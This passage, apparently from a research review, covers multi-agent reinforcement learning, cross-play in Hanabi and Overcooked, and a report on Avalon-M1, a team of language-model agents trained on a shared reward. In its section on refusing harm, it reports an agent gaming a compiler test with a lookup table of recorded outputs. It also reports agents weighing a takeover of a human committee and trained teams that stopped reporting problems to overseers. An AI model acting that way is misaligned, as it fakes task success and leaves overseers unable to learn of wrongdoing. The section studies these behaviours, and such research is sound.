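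A simpler solution is to train only one member. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, describes an orchestrator that learns to create subagents and give them tasks. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats what they report back as observations. The Kimi team chose this design to avoid unstable training and the problem of credit assignment. According to the report, the system can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps.

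The drawback is that the team's results cannot improve the subagents, as with a robot left on a fixed network. The orchestrator also tended to do all the work itself, which the researchers call "serial collapse". They countered this with a bonus for creating subagents, but that could encourage the orchestrator to create many with no useful work to do, so they added a second bonus for completed subtasks. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the final result. On broad search tasks, the system scored an F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison measures the benefit of using subagents but doesn't test whether freezing them was better than training them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, training only the main agent gave the lowest accuracy.

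### Missing information, poor coordination and divergent interests

A team can fail because a member lacks information, because the members' actions do not fit together, or because a member's reward favours actions that harm the team. These causes need different remedies, and only the third is a conflict.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a clear case of missing information. Four agents had to choose a landing zone for an aircraft. One suggested zone Bravo, and another, running on Kimi K3.1 Pro, agreed after using its own weather report to rule out a different zone. Nobody asked what Bravo's ground crew had reported, and the aircraft went to a flooded runway. The model failed all six test runs, although it chose the right zone when working alone with all the facts.

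How members exchange information can matter more than their ability. He and colleagues gave four copies of a 27-billion-parameter model different private facts about a decision, along with shared facts that pointed to a wrong answer. The copies were right 69% of the time after two rounds of debate and 96% when they only forwarded their private facts. One copy with all the facts and the same amount of computation was right 94% of the time.

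Teams can coordinate poorly even when the information they need is available. He and colleagues also tested teams on questions whose answers were scattered across more documents than one agent could read. Four agents that organized themselves often opened the same documents and answered only 20% of the questions. When instructions assigned different documents to different agents, the same model answered 86%. The lazy football player and the A/B trap are also examples of poor coordination, because the members would all benefit from a better arrangement but do not reach it by adjusting separately.

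| Cause | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Does the failure disappear when the member has all the facts? | The flooded runway |
| Poor coordination | Would a different set of actions raise the team's result without lowering anyone's reward? | Agents reading the same documents |
| Divergent interests | Can a member raise its own reward by lowering the team's result, or lose reward by raising it? | Two members staying at X under Shapley credit |

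An agent may withhold information because its interests conflict with its team's, or because it does not recognize that others need the information. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, a standard classification of team failures showed that agents withheld information in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after it, while the share in which they ignored teammates' input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. These figures are based only on what agents did, so they cannot distinguish between the two causes. Jha and colleagues' silent copies are better evidence of divergent interests, because they did better individually while their teams did worse.

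## Centralized training and tests with unfamiliar partners: where a trained team's goal is held

Engineers often train a team using components that they remove when training ends. For example, a program may combine all the members' observations, predict how well the team will do, and use that prediction to correct each member. If the finished team has a goal, it could lie in the removed components, in the individual members, or in how the members work together. One way to investigate is to pair members from teams trained separately with the same reward.

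### How a critic shapes the members

COMA is one of many training methods that use a critic, a network that predicts future reward, to evaluate the choices made by the members' policies, called *actors*. A centralized critic receives information about the whole team, while each actor receives only its own member's observations.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced an influential early version called MADDPG. In its basic form, the method changes member $i$'s policy in the direction

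$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathrm{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big].$$

Here $o_i$ is what member $i$ observes, $x$ is information about all members (in the simplest case, their observations), and $Q_i$ is the critic's prediction given $x$ and all members' actions. This is the REINFORCE update with this prediction in place of the reward that followed. For continuous actions such as wheel speeds, MADDPG shifts each action in the direction that raises the critic's prediction.

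The critic's input includes every agent's actions because teammates keep changing as they learn. Opening a certain door might help a robot's team early in training and harm it later, only because another robot has started to behave differently. If the critic's input includes the other robots' actions, the consequences of a given set of actions stay the same however the policies change.

MADDPG gives each member its own critic, so members can have different or even opposing rewards. Under a team reward, all members can share one critic. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, engineers no longer use MADDPG widely but have adopted its centralized critic in many other methods.

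One of these is MAPPO. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, describe its training loop, which works roughly as follows:

1. The members play a batch of games. At each step, every actor turns its member's observation and memory into a probability for each action and draws one. The critic predicts the team's future reward from the state of the whole game.
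2. The program compares successive predictions. If the critic predicted 0.3 before a step and 0.7 after it, the step gets a credit of about +0.4, adjusted for what happened later.
3. The program makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely, while limiting how far one update can change a policy.
4. It adjusts the critic so that its predictions come closer to the rewards that followed.
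5. After many rounds, the engineers keep the actors and discard the critic.

If the critic makes one prediction for the whole team, every member gets the same +0.4, no matter which one caused the improvement. A centralized critic therefore does not solve credit assignment by itself, so COMA adds a separate comparison for each member.

When the robots enter a real building, they have their policies, their observations, any memory the policies keep, and perhaps a radio. They usually have no reward signal and no central estimate of how the search is going. Teams trained with VDN or QMIX are partial exceptions because each member keeps its own part of that estimate, but they lose the component that combined the parts. If the search is failing, a robot can respond only to signs of failure it can observe.

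### How much the central critic matters

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of simulated battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and acts only on what that unit can observe. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used these battles to compare independent PPO (IPPO), in which the critic, like the agent, receives only one unit's observations, with published results for an early version of MAPPO. Yu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with an improved central critic. The table gives median win rates.

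| Battle | 2020, local critic | 2020, central critic | 2021, local critic | 2021, central critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 units against 8 | 60% | 9% | 84% | 88% |
| 8 units against 9 | 90% | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| 27 units against 30 | not reported | not reported | 70% | 94% |

The central critic's early failures seem to have come partly from its input. Yu and colleagues found that joining all the members' observations worked badly because the input became very large. The game's summary of its state left out details such as which actions a unit could take. A critic given both the summary and these details did about as well as a local critic in most of the 23 battles, and clearly better in the largest battle in the table.

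Members trained with IPPO still received a team reward and shared the weights of their actors and critics, so the comparison tests central information rather than centralized training as a whole. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that IPPO did poorly without its limit on how far each update can change a policy. They suggest that this limit keeps teammates from changing too abruptly, which would reduce one of the problems that central critics were meant to solve.

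Theory also gives a reason why a central critic may add little. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved that once the critics' predictions are accurate, central and local critics change the members' policies in the same direction on average. Their example is the Climb Game, in which two members each choose one of three actions. When member 1 chooses the first action, the team gets 11 if member 2 also chooses the first, −30 if member 2 chooses the second, and 0 if member 2 chooses the third.

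Suppose member 2 still chooses at random. When member 1 tries the first action, a central critic predicts 11, −30 or 0, depending on what member 2 does. A local critic always predicts the average, about −6.3. The two critics therefore discourage the first action equally on average, but the central critic's updates vary more from one attempt to the next. Both lead the members away from the best result, as in the A/B trap, even though the central critic correctly predicts that the best pair of actions would earn 11.

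In a follow-up, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that a critic can bias the updates if it is given the state of the world instead of the members' histories. Each member's policy acts on what that member has seen, which the state may not include.

These proofs assume accurate critics, but critics are still learning during training. Extra information may help them become accurate sooner, particularly in larger teams. Yu and colleagues found signs of this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to play each colour in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Two-player teams averaged 23.9 when trained with a central critic and 24.0 with a local critic. Five-player teams averaged 23.0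 with a central critic and 20.8 with a local one.

Even that gap may not be permanent. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used IPPO to reach a score of 24.1 in five-player Hanabi. Their networks and settings were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that a team can learn to play the game very well without a central critic.

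### Partners who learned different codes

A team's score with its own members is its *self-play* score. *Cross-play* pairs members from separately trained teams. For two teams of two, the cross-play score is

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected team reward and, for example, $\pi_1^2$ is the policy that team 1 learned for the second player. A large gap between self-play and cross-play shows that the members rely on conventions their new partners do not share.

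*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and gets 1. Members of separately trained pairs usually pull different levers when they meet, and average about 0.11. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

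Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, prepares agents for strangers by training each member with a partner for whom the program has relabelled interchangeable parts of the game:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathrm{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code such as "a red hint means discard your first card" then fails during training.

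Hu and colleagues applied this to SAD, a strong Hanabi method. They also tested a version of SAD with an extra task, predicting whether each of the player's own cards was playable. Forkel and colleagues instead used IPPO and changed only the weight of its entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions random during training. After training, their agents always took their policy's most probable action. The table gives average scores in two-player games.

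| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| IPPO, entropy weight 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| IPPO, entropy weight 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

All these agents did about equally well with their own partners, so their self-play scores didn't show how well they would do with others. In one failed SAD pairing, an agent hinted a colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

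Other-Play also helped agents play with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The members scored an average of 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

With four players, raising the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.05 increased Forkel and colleagues' cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. They proved that, in an idealized setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. However, this policy may perform poorly. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely play.

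Most of these tests pair different runs of the same program, which might be more alike than agents built by different engineers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues checked this in the game Yokai by training agents with 11 versions of the Other-Play code (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026). Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The similar scores support the usual test for one method in one game, but all the versions followed the same training rule.

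### Language models as unfamiliar partners

Language models can play a cooperative game without training on it together, so they have less chance to develop a private code. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 models play Hanabi. In one test, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini with a Grok 3 Mini gave a score between the two, without the collapse seen in SAD. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because they tested only one pair of models.

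The convention that seems obvious can still differ between models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called *Cat & Dog*, in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light to a partner, who guesses the animal. The team's reward is 10 for a correct guess and -10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal, but this reduces the reward by 5. Pairs with an agreed signal can earn 10, but strangers do best to remove the wall and earn 5.

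In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean a cat, reasoning that this was the usual order, while GPT-5.2 thought it natural for the light to mean a dog. Both were trying to earn the 10 points. A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models in this test remove the wall consistently.

Identical weights did not guarantee agreement either. As the first player, GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was a copy of itself, that rate fell to about 5%. It usually turned on the light instead, regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

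In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues got much better results by asking newer models to write programs that would play well with unfamiliar partners. Each model had up to two hours to write and revise its program, which it could test only in games it ran itself, without access to programs from other runs. The model did not take part in the final games. In the first kitchen of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with others. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196, and programs by different models also worked well together.

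The researchers also tested Hanabi agents with outside partners: bots trained on human games and a bot programmed to follow conventions that human players use.

| Two-player Hanabi agent | Same agent | Agent from another run | Bots trained on human games | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Fable 5.1's program | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
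| Fable 5.1's program, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by that program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The high-entropy agents were almost perfectly compatible with one another but did badly with both kinds of outsider. High cross-play scores between runs can therefore mean that every run learned the same unusual style of play. Giving Fable 5.1 a written description of the human conventions raised its program's score with the convention bot by more than five points. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network on the usual team reward and also encouraged it to imitate the program. The network played nearly as well as IPPO with its own partners and far better with the convention bot.

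The results depended on what the models were asked to do as well as on their ability. When asked for the highest possible self-play score in Overcooked V2, the more capable models wrote more specialized programs, with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. An agent may therefore fail with unfamiliar partners because its task gave it no reason to prepare for them.

Knowledge from the models' original training may have helped separate programs agree. Memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation, though, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, yet its programs had higher cross-play scores than every earlier method tested there.

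### Where the goal could be

The designer's reward function is the clearest statement of what the team is for, and it helps explain why the robots learned the policies they did. But the trained team does not use it. If an engineer changed the reward after training to count exits found instead of people found, the robots would behave exactly as before. The reward also does not determine how a team will pursue its goal, since SAD agents with the same reward learned incompatible codes.

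A central critic is closer to an internal estimate of the team's success, because it predicts the result from information about every member. But deleting it after training doesn't change the team's behaviour, and IPPO teams, which never have a central critic, can often do as well. Waibel's robots learned to cooperate with no critic at all. In the Climb Game, the critic correctly estimates the best result, but the members fail to act on that estimate. The critic is better regarded as a tool for shaping the policies than as the place where a trained team's goal is held.

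The shared weights remain after training, and changing them can redirect every member at once, so the network is a stronger candidate than the critic for where the team's goal is held. In self-play, the network can also store a code for hints, including how to give one and how to read one. But teams with separate networks can also learn from a team reward, so shared weights cannot be where every team's goal is held.

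That leaves the members' individual policies and the fit between them. Cross-play separates these because it changes an agent's partner without changing the agent. SAD agents averaged almost 24 points with their own partners and 2.52 with other SAD agents, so the competence at Hanabi belonged to the pairing rather than to either agent alone. Floreano's clonal robots probably had a similar limitation, because some colonies signalled near food and others near poison. A robot moved from the first kind of colony to the second could follow the other robots' lights to the poison.

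Competence does not always depend so heavily on one partner. Some Overcooked V2 kitchens require players to settle on a convention during the game. In one of them, ordinary self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with others, while Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 with their own partners and 218 with others. Chirra and colleagues found that some of these programs signalled the convention they intended to use, noticed when a partner departed from it, and tried to establish a new one. Much of the ability to coordinate with a new partner was therefore in the programs themselves.

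A team member can have the team's goal and still fail in cross-play. Two drivers from countries that drive on opposite sides of the road may both want to avoid a collision and still cause one. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were pursuing the same 10 points when they misunderstood each other. Success does not show that the members have the goal either, because two agents may follow compatible rules without either representing the result those rules produce.

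A member's behaviour after a misunderstanding is more informative. If it repeats a hint that its partner keeps misreading, it is following its signalling code even though this hurts the team's score. If it changes the hint until the team starts scoring again, its behaviour at least responds to the team's result. But a programmer could produce the same recovery with a rule that changes the hint whenever a partner responds unexpectedly, without referring to the score.

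## Reports on large teams of language-model agents

Teams of language models can now work on one task for hours. Developers' reports on them describe behaviour that cannot occur in a card game or a simulated kitchen, such as hiring and management. But most of these reports lack experimental control, because the developers trained or ran one system once and did not compare it with a version that differed in only one respect.

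Zarov and colleagues wrote the most detailed report, which describes Avalon-M1. Its agents all share the same weights and reward, so it is the closest anyone has come to testing the comparison with biology on a large model.

### A company run on one set of weights

The trained model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, about a tenth of which are active at a time. The researchers started from an open Nvidia model and trained it to imitate 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks from 147 environments, including software projects, financial trading and scientific problems.

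Each task begins with one agent, the chief executive, which can work alone or hire specialists, up to a limit of at most eight. It writes a job title and description for each specialist, chooses their tools and can fire them. The agents share files, post on a message board and send private messages. Any agent can also read the full record of what a teammate has seen and written, which makes the team less decentralized than the four robots. In Nayyar and colleagues' terms, private information becomes shared information when another agent reads it.

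A team's reward is the sum of everything its agents earn:

$$R = \sum_{k}\sum_{t} r_{k,t},$$

where $r_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ earns at moment $t$. The program usually compares 16 attempts at the same task. Suppose that in one attempt a programmer's work earns 8 points, the chief executive's earns 2 and a tester's earns none, for a total of 10. If the 16 attempts average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, every token (word fragment) that any of the three agents generated gets a weight of +1.5. The tester gets this credit whether it found a vital bug or did nothing. The Kimi K2.5 team had frozen its subagents to avoid this problem, but Zarov and colleagues simply accepted the noise and used large batches of attempts.

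Two other rules affected what the teams learned. The program penalized a team for hiring fewer specialists than its limit allowed, which partly explains why the teams were large. It also stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Under a time limit, delegating helps if the team gets more done before time runs out, whereas without one a single agent could earn the same total by working longer.

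Zarov and colleagues compare the weights to a gene pool, meaning that roles that help teams succeed become more common. Suppose the chief executive writes a job description for a "verifier", and a specialist with that description finds a hole in a proof. If the team does well, the update makes both the job description and the checking more likely. One network therefore learns both to create the role and to fill it. A genome similarly encodes both the signals that direct a cell to specialize and the cell's response to them.

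### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

The teams changed considerably over the 200 steps.

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, as a share of hires on software builds | about 1% | 11% |
| Software plans that divide the building work by component | 71% | 36% |
| Software plans with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |
| Teams with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
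| Tokens spent on peer review, per hour of team activity | 900 | 2,900 |
| Teams in which a specialist plans or offers to help a teammate | 10% | nearly 60% |

A lead engineer mainly built things. It made twice as many productive tool calls as other specialists and spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as one another's, and the chief executive also relied on it to follow the team's progress. By Gardner's standard, this fit between the parts is better evidence of organization for a purpose than a high score.

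However, the model may have learned this arrangement from human writing, and reinforcement learning could then have made it more common. "Lead engineer" is an ordinary job title, and Zarov and colleagues compare these teams to the "surgical team" in Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which assistants support one main programmer. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how much the roles come from the model's earlier training.

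Some of the measures would have risen anyway because attempts got longer, from an average of 1.3 hours at the start of training to 2.5 hours at the end. If reviews occurred at random and at a constant rate, this alone would raise the share of teams with at least one review from 40% to about 63%, which is most of the observed change. The number of tokens teams spent on reviewing per hour is better evidence, and it more than tripled. The share of hires with reviewing titles also doubled, from 13% to 26%. Longer attempts explain much less of the increase in help, since the same calculation raises that share only from 10% to about 18%.

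One would expect agents with a collective reward to offer each other help. In one task about betting on American football, a specialist noticed that a teammate's forecasting model was missing from the shared files, asked the teammate how it was going and offered to help. But the measure counts plans and offers even when they led to nothing.

The teams' higher scores came mostly from extra computation. On the proof problems where the team scored 39.0%, a single agent scored 38.8% when the researchers made it keep working until it had generated as many tokens as the team. Eight agents that worked separately, with another copy of the model choosing the best answer, scored 34.8%. Across the benchmarks where teams beat a single agent, having one agent work longer produced about four fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since the researchers estimated that it needed only about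 a third of the time. The team's members therefore depend on one another even less than its higher scores suggested.

### Games with separate payoffs

Agents in training had no reason to compete with their teammates. To find out how they would behave if each had its own payoff, Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200, in games from economics and similar invented scenarios.

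In the *stag hunt*, eight players each choose stag or hare. Hare guarantees a player 4 points. Stag is worth more, but only if at least six players choose it. During training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff and their doubts about what the others would do, but they did not express more self-interest.

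Such doubts can be self-fulfilling. If each of the other seven players independently chooses stag 98% of the time, the eighth player almost always succeeds by choosing stag too. If they choose it 56% of the time, the eighth player succeeds in only about a third of cases. Everyone choosing hare is a person-by-person optimum, like both members choosing B in the A/B game. The decline is a failure of coordination and does not show that the agents' interests diverged.

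Players' interests do diverge in the *public-goods game*. Each player can keep points or put them into a fund that benefits everyone, and does better by keeping them whatever the others do. The average contribution was 49% at step 50, peaked at 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and was about 51% at step 200. Despite the fall from the peak, the first and last versions tested did not differ significantly. The later versions still began generously but often gave nothing by the final round. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. Policing by workers has a similar effect in honeybee colonies.

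In another game with two teams, each agent could spend points on itself, its own team, harming the other team, or a common fund for everyone. Spending on harm fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12% in the last few versions. The agents kept much of what they stopped spending on harm, and never gave more than 1% to the common fund.

In the game closest to a body cell's sacrifice, a crew of eight has too little air, and six can survive if two leave to die. At step 50, an average of 5.23 survived, because sometimes more agents left than necessary. In later versions, fewer agents left unnecessarily, and the average reached 5.60. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, however, the crew drew lots, most of the agents chosen refused to go, and nobody took their place before the air ran out.

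Zarov and colleagues conclude that training did not make the agents simply selfish or collective-minded. Cooperation persisted where it was enforced or rewarded within the game, and tended to weaken where it depended on trust. Although the agents had identical weights, they did not treat their payoffs as shared but responded to the separate payoffs in their instructions, as the models in Malenfant's experiment could also do. Training on common objectives therefore does not guarantee that agents will generally put the group first.

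### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

Even when all members are trained on one reward, that reward may not capture what the designers want. In one environment, teams had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One agent used an existing compiler to record the correct outputs for the available test programs and stored them in a lookup table. This scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The agents had no conflict with one another over the table, because it raised every agent's reward. Zarov and colleagues found and closed many such loopholes during training.

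The researchers also tested whether teams would do something seriously harmful and whether they would tell a human about it. In one scenario, agents could revoke a human committee's control. In another, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report for a dangerous product. In the third, which recreates a real incident from July 2026, agents faced pressure from other agents to join a cyberattack that would help them complete an impossible task.

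Almost all the agents refused, but the pattern for reporting was different. None of the 2,400 agents in the first scenario took control from the committee, although most considered it. In every version of the model, at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign the report. No agent joined the cyberattack.

| Who reported the problem | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 190 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
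| Takeover: teams contacting the inspector-general | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Safety report: engineers contacting the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 68% | 53% |
| Cyberattack: teams contacting the evaluation staff | 77% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% |

The decline was large and lasting for the takeover and the cyberattack, but it reversed for the safety report, where the net change was not statistically significant. Agents generally still recognized the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the staff in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had to change the model that played the agents applying the pressure. From step 186 onwards, they used the version under test instead of the version from step 150. The drop in actual reports came before this change.

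Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "insularity" and suggest that agents stopped reporting to outsiders because training never rewarded it. This is plausible, since writing to an outsider under a deadline leaves less time for the task. A team reward might add to the effect by directing all the agents' attention to one another. But the researchers did not test either explanation, and they cite earlier work in which single agents also reported wrongdoing less when their tasks were more complex and they had more alternatives to reporting.

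Whatever the cause, the results show that a team can keep refusing to cause harm while becoming much less likely to report problems to the people responsible for it. A test that measured only refusals would have found almost no change.

### The comparison that is missing

Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent on the same environments with the same amount of computation, because they could not afford to. Without that comparison, the team reward is only one possible cause of the changes in the games and in reporting. The deadline or the choice of tasks could also have caused them, as could reinforcement learning in general, which can weaken habits a model learned earlier. The researchers also report no tests in these scenarios from before step 50, when a quarter of the training was already complete.

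A single-agent run would show whether training in teams made a difference, but it would not isolate the effect of the shared reward. For that, the researchers would also need teams with the same tools and tasks whose members were each rewarded for their own results, as in the number task of Jha and colleagues. To find out what the shared weights contributed, they would need a third comparison, with a separate network for each role. Ideally, they would train each arrangement several times, since the swings between neighbouring versions in the public-goods game and the safety-report scenario suggest that another run might end differently.

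The program also fixed part of the team's structure in advance. It supplied a chief executive and a form for reporting to it, and it penalized teams for hiring too few specialists. Teams did not have to hire lead engineers or reviewers, so the increase in those roles is more informative than the existence of a hierarchy with a chief executive at the top.

A single case can still show that something is possible. Avalon-M1 shows that developers can train teams of up to nine agents for hours at a time without working out what each agent contributed. A single case can also disprove a general rule, such as the claim that hierarchies form only in teams trained on a collective reward. But to show that the reward caused a hierarchy, researchers need to know what would have happened under a different reward.

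### Hierarchies without collective training

The counterexample to that rule comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Zarov and colleagues, it describes a team of a hundred agents with only messaging tools that worked on translating mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. About a dozen agents became sub-leads between the main lead and the rest. The weights did not change while the team worked, so this hierarchy formed within one episode. Another team running on the same model stayed flat on a task involving a knowledge base.

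In Avalon-M1, by contrast, hierarchy became more common over many updates to the weights. An observer who saw only one finished team could not tell the two histories apart, just as a biologist could not tell from a herd's speed why its deer evolved to run fast. The hundred agents may have adopted the two levels because the task called for them, using what the model had already learned about organizing work. Zarov and colleagues do not describe how Anthropic trained the model, so earlier training in teamwork could also have contributed.

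Telling agents to form a hierarchy does not necessarily help them. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported an experiment in which swarms of agents had 12 hours to build a video game. Some swarms were told only to form teams and work together, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had to follow a chief executive's assignments. The instructions made little difference, and all three kinds of swarm produced bad games. As the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller fraction of their proposed code changes made it into the shared project.

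People can also supply part of a team's organization. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof took 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. While working on the problem, agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of their text was therefore probably their own work rather than messages to each other.

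OpenAI's staff made several of the decisions that Avalon's chief executive makes for its team, and some that it cannot. They chose the problems and gave different versions of them to different groups of agents. After about a hundred agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Partway through, the staff also replaced the agents' model with a further-trained version. They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

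This arrangement makes it hard to say whose goal it was. Some groups had instructions to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down. The groups could not all succeed, but either answer would have given OpenAI what it wanted. Each group's immediate goal came from its instructions, but people outside the groups decided to pursue whichever answer was true and to move agents towards the most promising problem.

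OpenAI does not say whether it trained the model on team rewards, so the agents' success is not evidence for or against collective training. It is also unclear how much using a team helped because, as Zarov and colleagues note, OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent.

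## Comparative evidence: alignment set by a designer and alignment that evolved

Engineers choose a trained team's rewards and decide which networks to copy, so its members usually compete only as much as the engineers allow. The mechanisms that limit competition among the cells of a body or the insects of a colony had to evolve without a designer, and cheats still get past them. Comparing the two helps identify what protects a trained team from internal conflict and what might happen without that protection.

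### How bodies and colonies limit cheating

Biologists call a gene or a line of cells a cheat if it spreads at the expense of its group. The term doesn't imply intention. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, names kin selection and the repression of such competition within groups as the two main forces behind cooperation.

An animal that grows from a single cell begins without rival lineages, so a cell that exploits its neighbours can appear only through a new mutation. This protection weakens as the body grows, because every cell division can introduce mutations. A mutant lineage that left 10% more descendants per round of division than the cells around it would grow almost 14,000-fold relative to them after 100 rounds.

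Cancer spreads in this way. Bourke counts it as a true conflict because the body's eggs and sperm do not carry the mutations that make the tumour grow. Most cancers die with their host, but Frank points out that selection within a body can be fast enough for a harmful trait to spread anyway. Mice and humans have roughly the same incidence of cancer, although humans have far more cell divisions in which it could start. The biologist Leonard Nunney suggested that larger and longer-lived animals have evolved stricter controls on cell growth. A few cancers outlive their hosts. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey cites tumours of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another.

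Early separation of the germline limits a different kind of cheating, in which a mutant lineage produces eggs or sperm and leaves other cells to build the body. The nematode *C. elegans* sets its germline aside after only four cell divisions, according to *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*. Mutations that arise later in other cells cannot reach the next generation. In some colonial sea squirts, by contrast, colonies can fuse, and certain lineages then produce only germ cells and none of the shared body. Early separation does not stop a tumour from killing the animal, and it is far from universal. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that many animals depart from the standard pattern to some degree, so some potential for selection among cells is normal.

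Fair meiosis gives each of an animal's two versions of a gene an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. A gene can then leave more copies only if the animal has more offspring, which benefits all its other genes too. A *meiotic driver* is a gene that enters more than half of the eggs or sperm. Suppose a driver enters 95% of a male's working sperm but reduces his number of offspring by a fifth. For every offspring that a male without the driver would have, the driver leaves 0.76 copies, whereas a fairly transmitted gene in the male without it leaves 0.5. The driver therefore spreads even though it makes males less fertile.

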